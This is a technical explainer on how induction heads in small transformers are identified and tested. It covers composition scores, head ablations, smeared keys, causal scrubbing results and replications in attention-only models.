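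The corrected plot still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall than the original. The main difference is that a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens also feeds two of the induction heads. This undermines the original reading that these heads depend on a single first-layer head. Olah considers the result consistent with what the team had seen in other models, where induction heads often use more than the minimal circuit. Causal tests later gave separate evidence that the keys receive extra inputs.

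### What a score leaves out

The composition score doesn't measure the sign of a connection, which the eigenvalues show, or its strength. For example, doubling W_O' doubles the K-composition term in the attention score but leaves the K-composition score unchanged.

The K score also does not depend on where the first head attends, since the formula does not include that head's query-key matrix. A head that copies from the current token and one that copies from the previous token have the same K score if their W_OV matrices are equal.

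A high score also does not guarantee that real inputs use the shared subspace. In the altered hand-built circuit, the last four dimensions are empty before the first layer, so the previous-token head reads and writes nothing, yet its K score is 0.5. The formula weights all input directions equally, but a trained model's embeddings occupy some directions far more than others. Wang says his map of GPT-2 likewise shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". Even if information flows through the subspace, other heads may supply it too, so only an intervention on the running model can show whether the model's predictions depend on the connection.

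In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found that composition scores changed substantially after standard preprocessing, which simplifies a model's weights without altering its output. One possible cause is merging layer normalisation's learned scale into W_K, which stretches some directions relative to others and so changes the weights p_k in the formula above.

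### Splitting heads into singular components

A head may use only one or two of its 64 output dimensions to send information to a particular later head. If both heads have flat spectra, one output direction lies entirely within the later head's key subspace, and the other 63 are randomly oriented, the K score is about 0.039, barely above the chance level of 0.036.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, score the components of a head separately. Write W_OV' as a sum of components s_k u_k v_k^T, where v_k is the direction the component reads, u_k the direction it writes and s_k its singular value. The K score of one component simplifies to

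    ‖W_QK u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖

because s_k appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the example, the aligned component scores 0.125, more than three times the typical score of the others. The squared score of the whole head is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by s_k², which is why one strong channel can disappear in it.

Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that "inhibition heads" make a "mover head" attend less to the repeated name, so that the mover head copies the other one. Scores computed from whole matrices were not reliably higher for pairs of heads known to interact than for random pairs, but when components were scored separately, a few stood out clearly. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five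 standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with mover head 9.9. Zeroing the top-scoring component of an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 per cent, although one of the four heads had little effect alone.

The same method found no outlying component between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so splitting the score into components is less useful for the kind of connection the score was first used to find. The difference probably comes from how much information the heads have to communicate. An inhibition head can signal "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name" using a single dimension, while a previous-token head has to identify any of 50,000 tokens, which by the earlier estimates takes many of its 64 dimensions.

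Rotary encoding also makes W_QK vary with the distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues therefore consider their Q and K scores unavailable for models that use it, but they suggest scoring W_Q and W_K separately.

### Measuring overlap without singular values

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose an alternative, the projection kernel, which compares W_O' directly with W_K. It replaces each matrix with the subspace its directions span, which discards the singular values, and then sums the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. For 64-dimensional heads the score ranges from 0 to 64, and subspaces that share exactly m dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular score m. In 768 dimensions, random subspaces score 64²/768 on average, or about 5.3.

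Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel with the composition score on a two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens library, using its two strongest previous-token heads and its two strongest induction heads. The projection kernel was large for both pairs that connected a previous-token head to the stronger induction head, and small for every other pair in the model. The composition score was large for only one of those two pairs and relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

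In GPT-2 small, the two measures ranked head pairs similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for connections into keys. But among the pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlation was −0.11. This matters because researchers usually look only at the highest scores. The projection kernel was also better at identifying heads with known roles in the name task, but Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that this test covers only the kinds of connection found in one task.

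### Scores across a whole model

For the induction circuit, the original composition score works better in GPT-2 small than the results of Merullo and colleagues might suggest. Wang found that previous-token head 4.11 ranked first for K-composition with each of the model's five induction heads. A connection spread over many dimensions can raise the score of the whole matrix even when no single component stands out. But Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 4.11 also has high projection-kernel values with the keys of many other heads, so its five first-place rankings are weaker evidence of a connection specific to the induction heads than they appear.

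Wang's survey also shows that an above-chance score does little to single out a pair of heads. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of the K-composition scores were at least two standard deviations above the random baseline and 34 per cent were at least two below. In randomly initialised models, only 2 to 3 per cent were that far from the baseline on either side. Wang therefore selected connections by comparing each pair with others that had the same kind of composition and were separated by the same number of layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidates across the three kinds of composition.

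V-composition was suppressed more often than strengthened in GPT-2 small, where 65 per cent of its scores were well below chance and 25 per cent well above. This fits its small role in the 2021 model. In training checkpoints from two Pythia models, scores above chance appeared within the first thousand steps, and scores below chance appeared only between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Training thus seems to strengthen some connections between heads before it suppresses others.

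The selected connections divided GPT-2's heads into five groups, one of which contained all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of that group's 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7 per cent of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of 30 heads. This shows that the group matters for induction, but it doesn't show that every connection within the group matters.

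Wang also pooled the scores of all heads to find directions that many of them share. Deleting the two directions most tied to position removed 92 per cent of the induction advantage in GPT-2 small and 86 per cent in Pythia-2.8B. But it also raised loss on ordinary text, by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and 9.7 in Pythia-2.8B. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the deletion destroyed far more than induction in the larger model.

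Other recent methods also use the activations from a particular text. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to W_QK and divides the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components to trace circuits for individual prompts. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats each pair of singular vectors of W_QK as a lock and key. Information passes between two tokens only if their vectors activate both halves of a pair and the source also activates an input direction of W_OV. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits W_Q and W_K into learned subcomponents instead of singular vectors. It measures how each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent, both from the weights alone and for a given input.

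## Removing heads and shifting keys by hand

Weights show only what a pair of heads could do, so researchers also change the model as it runs and measure how much its loss rises. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token, averaged over a text, in nats.

### Limiting how many heads a route may use

Elhage and colleagues had set aside the 144 virtual attention heads, the two-head routes in the path expansion, because none of them showed significant V-composition. But 144 small effects could still add up to a large one. Nobody can zero these routes directly, because they appear only in the expanded equation and not as separate activations. The researchers' solution, which they call term importance analysis, is to run the model several times on the same text:

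1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the same patterns, this time adding the outputs saved in run 2 and saving the new ones. The heads in run 2 read nothing but embeddings, so the logits now include routes through one head but none through two.
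4. Repeat with the outputs saved in run 3. The second-layer heads in that run read the first layer's outputs, so the logits now include the two-head routes as well. In a two-layer model nothing is missing any more, and the loss equals that of the intact model.

The drop in loss from run 2 to run 3 measures the contribution of the one-head routes, and the drop from run 3 to run 4 measures what the two-head routes add. Elhage and colleagues found that the two-head routes added little, though they caution that virtual heads may matter more in larger models. When they split the one-head routes by layer, the results suggested focusing on the second layer. The bug that distorted their composition scores does not affect these results, because the procedure measures loss directly and uses no matrix norms.

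The procedure cannot measure K-composition because every later run reuses attention patterns saved from the intact model, where the first layer has already shaped the second layer's keys. In the hand-built circuit, on S A B C A, the loss on B is 1.74 with the direct path alone and 0.03 once the one-head routes are included. Adding the two-head routes changes nothing. All of the improvement comes from the induction head's own route, so the previous-token head appears to contribute nothing, although the induction head could not have found B without it.

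Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition, but they report results only for V-composition.

### Removing one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues trained attention-only models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, saved 200 snapshots of each during training, and measured the effect of removing each head.

Their measure of in-context learning is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th, over 10,000 texts. A model that makes good use of context has a negative score. In models with more than one layer, the size of this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. The choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary, but position 50 is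 far enough into a text for its language and type to be clear, and position 500 is near the end of the 512-token samples.

To identify induction heads, the researchers gave the models a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens right after earlier occurrences of the current token. A copying score measures whether the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. In the attention-only models, the heads with high prefix-matching scores were in the last layer.

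A full ablation replaces a head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream change. Olsson and colleagues emphasise ablations that preserve the attention patterns instead. They first run the model normally and save the patterns, then run it again with the head's output set to zero and every head forced to use its saved pattern. Later heads may receive different values, but they attend to the same positions as before.

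For a head in the last layer the two methods are equivalent, since no later head reads its output. They can differ greatly for a previous-token head, as the hand-built circuit shows on S A B C A:

| Head removed | Attention patterns | Probability of B | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.967 | 0.03 |
| Induction head | recomputed or preserved | 0.175 | 1.74 |
| Previous-token head | recomputed | 0.096 | 2.34 |
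| Previous-token head | preserved | 0.967 | 0.03 |

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared to supply almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models from the start of the abrupt change until the end of training.

Ablation is easier to interpret in these models than in ones with MLP layers. The direct path cannot use context, so any in-context learning must come from the heads. With the attention patterns held fixed, zeroing a head's output only subtracts the terms containing that head from the logits, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. In a model with MLP layers, zeroing a head might also disrupt neurons that had adapted to its usual output, even if the head did nothing important. The researchers therefore regard their ablations of small models with MLP layers as only suggestive about the main source of in-context learning, and they ran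 no ablations on their full-scale models.

Because the score is a difference between two losses, it can show more in-context learning even when the model gets worse at both positions. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 nats at token 50 and by 0.2 at token 500, the gap between them grows by 0.1. Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context, so damaging the first kind of prediction leaves more room for context to reduce the loss.

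A second measure, based on individual tokens, avoids this problem. During the abrupt change, models got better at predicting some tokens and worse at predicting others. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The researchers recorded such changes for 10,000 tokens and compared them with the changes caused by removing each head. Removing an induction head tended to reverse what the model had learned in that period. Removing one head in the six-layer attention-only model had a similar effect even though it was not an induction head, and the researchers could not explain why.

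Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance if several do the same job. Olsson and colleagues note that the final layer normalisation may hide part of a removal's effect by rescaling what remains. The softmax does something similar. If the hand-built circuit had two identical induction heads, each copying with a strength of 2.5, instead of one with a strength of 5, removing either alone would raise the loss on B by 0.30 nats. Removing both would raise it by 1.71 nats, nearly three times the sum of the separate effects.

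These experiments show that the model depends on what the induction heads write. They provide little evidence about where the heads get their keys, because preserving the patterns also preserves whatever the previous-token heads contributed to them. Full ablation removes that contribution. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, zeroed eight or nine previous-token heads in each of three models. Top-1 accuracy on synthetic induction fell from 4.05 per cent to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1 per cent to zero in OLMo 1B, and from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent in OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token.

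The effect is in the direction the circuit predicts, but the baselines are very low. An accuracy of 1 per cent is 20 correct answers in 2,000 sequences. The random-head controls also may not match the number or layers of the heads removed here, because Xu gives exactly the same control figures for another test that removed only three or four induction heads. Even a clean result would not isolate K-composition, because full ablation removes everything the previous-token heads do, including their effects on queries, values and other heads.

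### Smeared keys

One can also supply the part of the circuit that one-layer models lack, instead of removing a part. Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads caused the abrupt gain in in-context learning or only appeared at the same time. Both might have had a common cause. For instance, the models might have just learned to use one layer's output in another, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together.

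They therefore changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current position's key and the preceding one's:

    k_j  ←  σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head has its own trainable number α, which the logistic function σ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The first position has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. Queries and values do not change. A one-layer model with 12 heads gains only 12 parameters.

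The attention score then has two parts:

    score_ij = σ(α) x_i^T W_QK x_j + (1 − σ(α)) x_i^T W_QK x_(j−1)

In the first layer, the part of x_(j−1) that depends on the token is just W_E t_(j−1). The second part of the score therefore contains

    t_i^T W_E^T W_QK W_E t_(j−1)

This compares the current token with the token before the source, as the K-composition term t_i^T M t_(j−1) does in a two-layer model. The only difference is that the matrix in the middle no longer includes the previous-token head's W_OV. The matching matrix is now the head's ordinary QK circuit. If that circuit has a strong diagonal and σ(α) is close to zero, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Because the values are not shifted, the head copies that token rather than the one before it.

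With this change, the hand-built circuit needs only one head. When σ(α) = 0, the QK circuit is 6I and the OV circuit is 5I, a four-dimensional residual stream is enough, and B again has a probability of 0.967 after S A B C A. When σ(α) = 0.2, the scores match those from the leaky previous-token head that put 0.2 of its attention on the current token, and B's probability is 0.950.

Smeared keys are less flexible than K-composition. A smeared head in the first layer has to use the same W_QK for a source's own token and the token before it, and α fixes the balance between them at every position. With K-composition, a separate record of the preceding token lets the later head test for that token alone. But smeared keys remove the obstacle in one-layer models. The impossibility proof by Sanford and colleagues also no longer applies, because it assumes that a source's key doesn't depend on its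 neighbours.

Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, and trained ordinary models in the same way. The one-layer smeared model went through the abrupt change and developed in-context learning, while the ordinary one-layer model did not. In the two-layer smeared model, the change came earlier than in the ordinary one, with the formation of induction heads and the gain in in-context learning shifting together. If induction heads had been only one of several major causes, the researchers would have expected part of the gain to come early and the rest at the usual time.

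The one-layer result is the more informative of the two. It shows that once a head's keys contain the preceding token, training finds suitable matching and copying weights without a second layer. A general ability to compose heads cannot explain the improvement, because a one-layer model has no later head to read what an earlier one wrote. The ordinary one-layer model was not simply too small either, since 12 extra numbers were enough to change the outcome.

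The earlier change in the two-layer model would make sense if an ordinary model spends part of its training building a previous-token head, but the experiment does not test that explanation directly.

Smeared keys have uses besides induction. For example, a head could use them to attend to tokens that follow "Mr", whatever the current token is. Some of the one-layer model's gain may come from such fixed patterns, although induction heads formed there too.

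The experiment shows that shifted keys are sufficient for induction, but not that ordinary models get them through K-composition. The architecture provides the shift, so the model doesn't have to learn it, and a two-layer model without this help could in principle solve the problem another way. Olsson and colleagues are similarly cautious about larger models, describing induction heads as the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning and accepting that other mechanisms may contribute as models grow or train for longer. A later toy replication used smeared keys as a convenient way to study induction in one layer. Finding out where an ordinary induction head gets its keys requires altering its keys, queries and values separately, as Redwood Research did by replacing each input with one computed from different text.

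## Causal scrubbing: testing the explanation by swapping in other text

In the textbook account, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head. To test this, one can run the model on one text but take chosen inputs to the induction head from a run on another. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022) turns this idea into a general method and applies it to induction heads in a small language model.

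### Turning an explanation into swaps

An explanation of a model's behaviour implies that some activations don't matter to that behaviour. If the explanation is right, replacing those activations with ones from another text should leave the model's average loss unchanged. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the replacements the explanation allows, then measures the loss.

If an activation is irrelevant under the explanation, the replacement can come from any text. If the activation represents some feature under the explanation, the replacement must come from a text where that feature has the same value. For example, suppose the vector at a position matters only because it encodes that the previous token was A. Replacing it with a vector from another text where the previous token was also A should not hurt the model's performance. The algorithm works backwards from the output to the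 input and chooses replacements at every step, so one prediction can combine activations from many texts.

Redwood Research prefers replacing activations with ones from other text to setting them to zero or to their average. Zeros and averages can give later layers values that never occur in normal use, and they remove variation the model may depend on. Activations from other text have normal size and variation, but no connection with the correct answer.

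However, a replacement can also push the model toward a wrong prediction. When we set all the previous-token records to zero in the hand-built circuit, the loss on B after S A B C A was 2.34. If the records come from the text S C A B C instead, position 3 holds the record "A", so the induction head attends to the C at that position and the loss on B rises to 4.97. Such false matches are common in a vocabulary of only four tokens, but in one of 50,000 they would mostly involve frequent tokens.

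### The model and the selected tokens

The model had two attention-only layers of eight heads each and handled positions the same way as the 2021 models. The researchers used 300-token sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They looked at attention patterns to pick head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads.

They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. To find these, they took each pair of neighbouring tokens A B in the corpus and compared two predictions of B. One was the bigram probability P. The other adjusted the bigram log-odds according to what had followed A earlier in the same text:

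    log-odds of B = ln(P / (1 − P)) + β(m − n)

m counts the earlier occurrences of A that B followed, n counts those that something else followed, and β controls how much these counts matter. If β is 2 and A has appeared twice before, followed by B both times, a bigram probability of 1 per cent rises to 36 per cent. The researchers kept a token A if the adjustment lowered the average loss of the bigram predictions by at least a small margin. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in a particular text, so the test also covers cases where the model has to determine whether to use induction at all.

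The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these examples. When heads 1.5 and 1.6 ran on another text and everything else ran on the correct one, the loss was 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of this gap that it closed:

    loss recovered = (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

L is the loss after the swaps. A score of 100 per cent means the swaps left the overall loss unchanged, and 0 per cent means they raised it as much as scrambling the output of both heads does. Scores can fall outside this range.

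The gap is small, since the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls only from 0.85 to 0.81. This makes the scale sensitive, because it measures only what the induction heads contribute. In its other case study, on a model that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood Research set the zero point at the loss with shuffled labels. If the zero point here were a loss of 10, every hypothesis tested on the induction heads would score above 99 per cent.

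### The textbook account recovers 35 per cent

The researchers tested the three inputs separately, then together.

| Input to the induction heads | Kept from the correct text | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Embeddings | 90% |
| Keys | What head 0.0 copies from the previous token | 79% |
| Queries | Embeddings | 51% |
| All three at once | As above | 35% |

In the test of the keys, only the vector that head 0.0 copies from the previous position came from the correct text. The weight that head 0.0 gave to that position, everything it copied from elsewhere, the outputs of the other seven first-layer heads and the source token's own embedding all came from the other text. A score of 79 per cent under such strict conditions is good evidence that the induction heads use the previous-token record in their keys.

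The result was much worse for the queries, even though they need nothing from the first layer in the textbook account. Replacing the first layer's output in the queries removed about half of the induction heads' benefit. The query still contained the embedding of the correct current token, but it also contained first-layer output computed from a different text.

Some of the team behind the 2022 induction-heads paper roughly predicted the low combined score when the researchers described the experiment and asked them to guess the result.

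### Refining the hypothesis

The researchers then added to the hypothesis in stages. The last four columns give the percentage of loss recovered when they tested queries, keys and values separately and together.

| Hypothesis | Reason for the change | Q | K | V | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | – | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Include all first-layer heads, with attention weights from the other text | Many heads routinely attend to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
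| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three positions | The heads may match more than one token | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Leave heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 intact in queries and keys | Their attention depends on the text in ways that the swaps destroy | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. As 2, but in the queries treat 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as attending only to the current position | These heads mostly attend to copies of the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
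| 5. As 4, but in the keys separate typical from atypical positions of head 0.0 | Head 0.0 makes exceptions at certain tokens | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

In all six rows, the combined score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores, as one would expect if each set of swaps independently removed a fixed share of the heads' benefit. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the combined score is 35 per cent. The three separate shortfalls are therefore enough to explain the combined one, most of which comes from the queries.

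#### Copies of the current token

A first-layer head that attends to the current position adds a transformed copy of the current token's embedding, W_OV W_E t_i, to the residual stream. If the head does this often, training can adapt W_Q and W_V in the second layer to use the copy together with the original embedding. In the textbook account, the copy is irrelevant, so the swaps replace it with a copy of a token from the other text.

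Refinement 1 keeps these copies but still takes the attention weights from the other text. The induction heads can then rely on how much a first-layer head usually attends to a position, but not on how its attention responds to the text in question. This raised the score for queries from 51 to 76 per cent and the score for values to 97 per cent, where it stayed.

#### Matches longer than one token

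The longer matches described earlier would help with a name like "Dursley", which the tokeniser splits into " D", "urs" and "ley". The extra positions could also help determine whether an induction head should copy a particular B. Refinement 2 allows for both uses but does not distinguish between them. The researchers tried other sets of positions, but the last three, for both queries and keys, were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

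*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* gives more direct evidence of longer matches. The post describes a head in a two-layer attention-only model that stores a kind of average over the last four or five tokens. Together with an induction head, this head can continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens. The first-layer head in the corrected 2021 diagram also attends to the last several tokens and could play the same role.

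#### Heads that attend to the same token

Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend almost entirely to the current token and earlier copies of it. In one text, head 0.2 attended from the last " Democratic" to every " Democratic" in the context. In the first layer of this model, a value vector depends only on the token, so all the copies have the same one. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head writes the same vector however it divides its attention among the copies.

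Swapping the attention weights hides this simple behaviour. Suppose head 0.2 gives 0.3 of its attention to the current token and 0.7 to earlier copies of it, so it writes exactly W_OV W_E t_i. With weights from another text, it might still give 0.3 to the current position, but the other 0.7 would go to positions that now contain unrelated tokens, and only 0.3 of the correct vector would remain.

Refinement 3 avoids the problem by leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact, which brings the score to 91 per cent. But it no longer says anything about how the four heads work. Refinement 4 makes a specific claim about the same-token heads by splitting the output of each into two parts:

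    output_i = W_OV W_E t_i + (output_i − W_OV W_E t_i)

The part outside the brackets is the head's output if it attended only to the current position. The researchers kept this part from the correct text and took the rest from the other text. Testing the queries this way recovered 97 per cent, one point less than with the heads intact. For an induction head's queries, these three heads therefore act almost like a fixed transformation of the current token.

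Together, refinements 1, 2 and 4 raise the score for queries from 51 to 97 per cent. Of these 46 points, 35 come from refinements 1 and 4, which deal with the current token, and 11 from letting the queries use earlier tokens. The query mostly describes the current token, as in the textbook account, but that description doesn't come only from the embedding, as the account had assumed.

The same-token heads have other uses. Head 0.2 also attended from " GOP" to " Democratic" and " Party". The researchers suspect a link with soft induction, in which seeing A B leads the model to predict tokens like B after tokens like A.

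### Where the previous-token head looks elsewhere

After refinement 4, the largest remaining shortfall was in the keys. They recovered 91 per cent with head 0.0's attention taken from another text, compared with 97 per cent when that head and the same-token heads were intact. Head 0.0 usually attends one back, but the researchers found regular exceptions:

- The tokeniser splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens. In "I've", the head attends from "ve" past both of them to "I". It does the same to a lesser extent from the following word.
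- Curly quotation marks also take up two tokens each, and the head behaves unusually when either one is the previous token.
- When the previous token is "a" or "an", the head tends to attend two back.
- At a full stop or "to", it gives the current token more attention than usual.

Skipping an article or apostrophe may give the later head a more informative token to match, but the experiments do not test why the model learned these exceptions.

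Refinement 5 divides positions into typical and atypical using these rules. The head's attention at each position now has to come from a text where that position belongs to the same class. This is the kind of swap that preserves a feature, where the earlier refinements allowed any text. The score for keys rose from 91 to 94 per cent and the combined score from 86 to 89. (One sentence in the researchers' write-up gives the gain in keys as 94 to 97, which contradicts its own figures.)

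The two classes are crude. One class includes both full stops, where the head attends more to the current token, and words after "a", where it attends two tokens back. The rules also miss other exceptions. A finer classification would probably recover more, but it would make the explanation longer.

In the Redwood replication that Olsson and colleagues published, exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference. That result seems to conflict with these because the two experiments substituted different attention patterns. The replication used a perfect previous-token pattern, which can be wrong only where the head would have made an exception. A pattern from another text causes errors there too, and also at the unrelated positions where the head made exceptions in the other text. The two experiments also used different baselines, so their percentages are not directly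 comparable.

### What 35 per cent means

Under the textbook hypothesis, three paths carry everything that matters to the induction heads. A score of 35 per cent shows that this is false for heads 1.5 and 1.6. It does not show that the paths are missing or that they make up only 35 per cent of the mechanism, because the swaps replace correct information in the other paths with misleading information, and the score measures the combined damage from the loss and the replacement.

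In the hand-built circuit, the textbook hypothesis would recover all of the loss, because the induction head has no inputs beyond those the hypothesis describes. The trained heads have the same basic wiring but more inputs. Their values still come mainly from the attended token, and their keys still depend on the token before it. But their queries depend on a version of the current token already processed by the first layer, both queries and keys use more than one token, and the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token.

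The 79 per cent for keys would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also reported, as a control, the score when the keys come entirely from another text. If that score were close to zero, the previous-token record would account for nearly all of the 79 per cent, but if it were 30 per cent, the record would account for much less.

The kind of claim being tested also matters, because *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that Anthropic's papers define these heads in two ways, by their mechanism in two-layer attention-only models and by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The researchers chose heads 1.5 and 1.6 because their attention patterns looked like induction, then used causal scrubbing to test the mechanism. The heads can meet the behavioural definition even though the simplest version of the mechanism leaves out much of what they use.

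Some of the missing performance may not involve induction. The text was ordinary prose, and the researchers think the heads probably do other things too. Anything else useful the heads do on the selected tokens contributes to the gap of 0.053, so an explanation based on induction alone might never reach 100 per cent.

The people who developed the method have drawn different lessons from such scores. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95 per cent, but he regarded those tested so far as partially correct and did not know how useful a partially correct explanation was. In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris was more critical. He wrote that the results had shown induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people claimed, and that they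 had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The figures support his claim about induction heads. Whether they justify giving up interpretability research depends on how complete an explanation has to be for its intended use, which the experiment cannot determine.

### How much the score depends on the test

The choice of tokens makes the hypothesis look better. When the researchers measured the loss on all tokens instead, every hypothesis recovered less of it. They expect similar results from other ways of choosing tokens where induction helps, but this is a guess.

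This selection can also hide parts of the mechanism. Redwood Research notes that a model may have circuits that suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply. On texts where the heuristic works, those circuits only hurt the model's predictions, so an explanation that leaves them out can score too well. The tokens selected here are ones where copying usually helps, so the test could miss an input that stops an induction head from copying at the wrong moment.

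The choice of replacement text matters too. The researchers paired each example with one other text and used the same pairing in every experiment, which reduces random variation when comparing hypotheses. But in the combined test, this means the misleading parts of the queries and keys come from the same text and may match each other. A match would draw the head's attention to a position that was relevant only in that text. Taking the parts from separate texts would test a slightly different hypothesis and could give a different score.

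A vaguer hypothesis usually scores higher because it allows fewer swaps. An explanation in which every activation matters allows none and scores 100 per cent. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, give the example of an explanation whose every step just stores its inputs, which causal scrubbing always accepts. For this reason, the researchers did not stop at refinement 3, even though its 91 per cent is the highest score in the table. Refinement 5 describes the first layer in much more detail and scores only two points lower. The method has no formula for weighing added detail against a lower score.

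A false hypothesis can also pass when improvements on some examples cancel out damage on others. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, the test can swap it with the last number from another list. The swap removes the error in a quarter of cases, doubles it to 4 in another quarter, and changes nothing in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent.

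This kind of cancellation can happen only in a model that makes mistakes, since a model with no loss cannot improve. The induction model does make mistakes, and its scores are averages. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual examples instead, which some Redwood researchers had also begun to do. But if some of the model's behaviour is random noise that does not affect its average loss, an explanation judged this way would have to reproduce the noise to score well.

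In a comment on their post, one of the method's developers accepted that false hypotheses can pass and suggested treating causal scrubbing as a strong prediction that a hypothesis makes, not as a complete test of it. A failed prediction would then count against the hypothesis, but a successful one wouldn't prove it. The textbook account's low score is therefore firmer evidence than the final version's 89 per cent. The developer also proposed searching for the permitted swaps that do the most damage, instead of choosing them all at random. The induction study did not do this, so the final hypothesis may have weaknesses that its average score does not reveal.

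Causal scrubbing also makes only those changes that should not affect the output if the explanation is right. It never changes a feature that should matter and checks whether the output changes as expected. Jenner and colleagues contrast this with a method by Atticus Geiger and others, which makes matching changes in the model and the explanation and compares their outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind that method. For an induction circuit, such a test might replace the record "previous token A" at B with "previous token C". If the explanation is right, the induction head should then attend to B when the current token is C, and stop doing so when it is A.

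## Replications in small models trained on text

Since 2021, other researchers have looked for the induction circuit in two-layer attention-only models trained on ordinary text. Some analysed public weights, and others trained new models. Reanalysing the same weights can confirm the original interpretation, but showing that the circuit forms again requires a new training run.

### Open weights: the TransformerLens and ARENA models

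Neel Nanda's TransformerLens library lets users load small attention-only models and read or alter their activations. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, uses the library to teach the induction circuit. Students run a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A web guide to the unit, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, ranks the evidence they can collect. It treats attention patterns as clues, attribution (splitting the logits into each component's share) as a measure of contribution, and the weights as evidence of the mechanism.

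cohlem (2025), in *Interpretability*, describes such an exercise on a two-layer model whose weights the notes don't name. The input was a start token and 50 random tokens, repeated once. In the first layer, head 0.7 attended to the previous token. On this input, an induction head's attention pattern should show a diagonal stripe 49 positions back. The notes first list 1.4 and 1.7 as the heads with this stripe, and later 1.4 and 1.10, so only 1.4 is consistent.

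These notes describe K-composition between head 0.7 and the induction heads, but cohlem infers it from the attention patterns. As a further check, cohlem recommends measuring what each head adds to the logits, but gives no figures.

*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* reports measurements on a two-layer model from TransformerLens, in which the previous-token head is 0.3 and the induction head is 1.6. Head numbers don't change within a set of weights, so this is almost certainly not the model in cohlem's notes.

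After the random tokens A B C D A, the model gave B an average probability of 0.064 and D only 0.001, with a mean logit difference of 6.13. B's probability is low for a correct answer, but it is about 3,000 times that of a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens. In text, a token that has followed A once often doesn't follow it the next time, so a low probability makes sense. When the model had to match more than the current token to tell B from D, the mean logit difference fell to 0.32 for repeated sequences of five tokens and −0.14 for six.

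The post also tests the heads by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. The two runs use the same text, except that the first ends in A and the second in C, which changes the correct continuation from B to D. Patching head 1.6 had a large effect at every sequence length, which is good evidence that this head makes the prediction.

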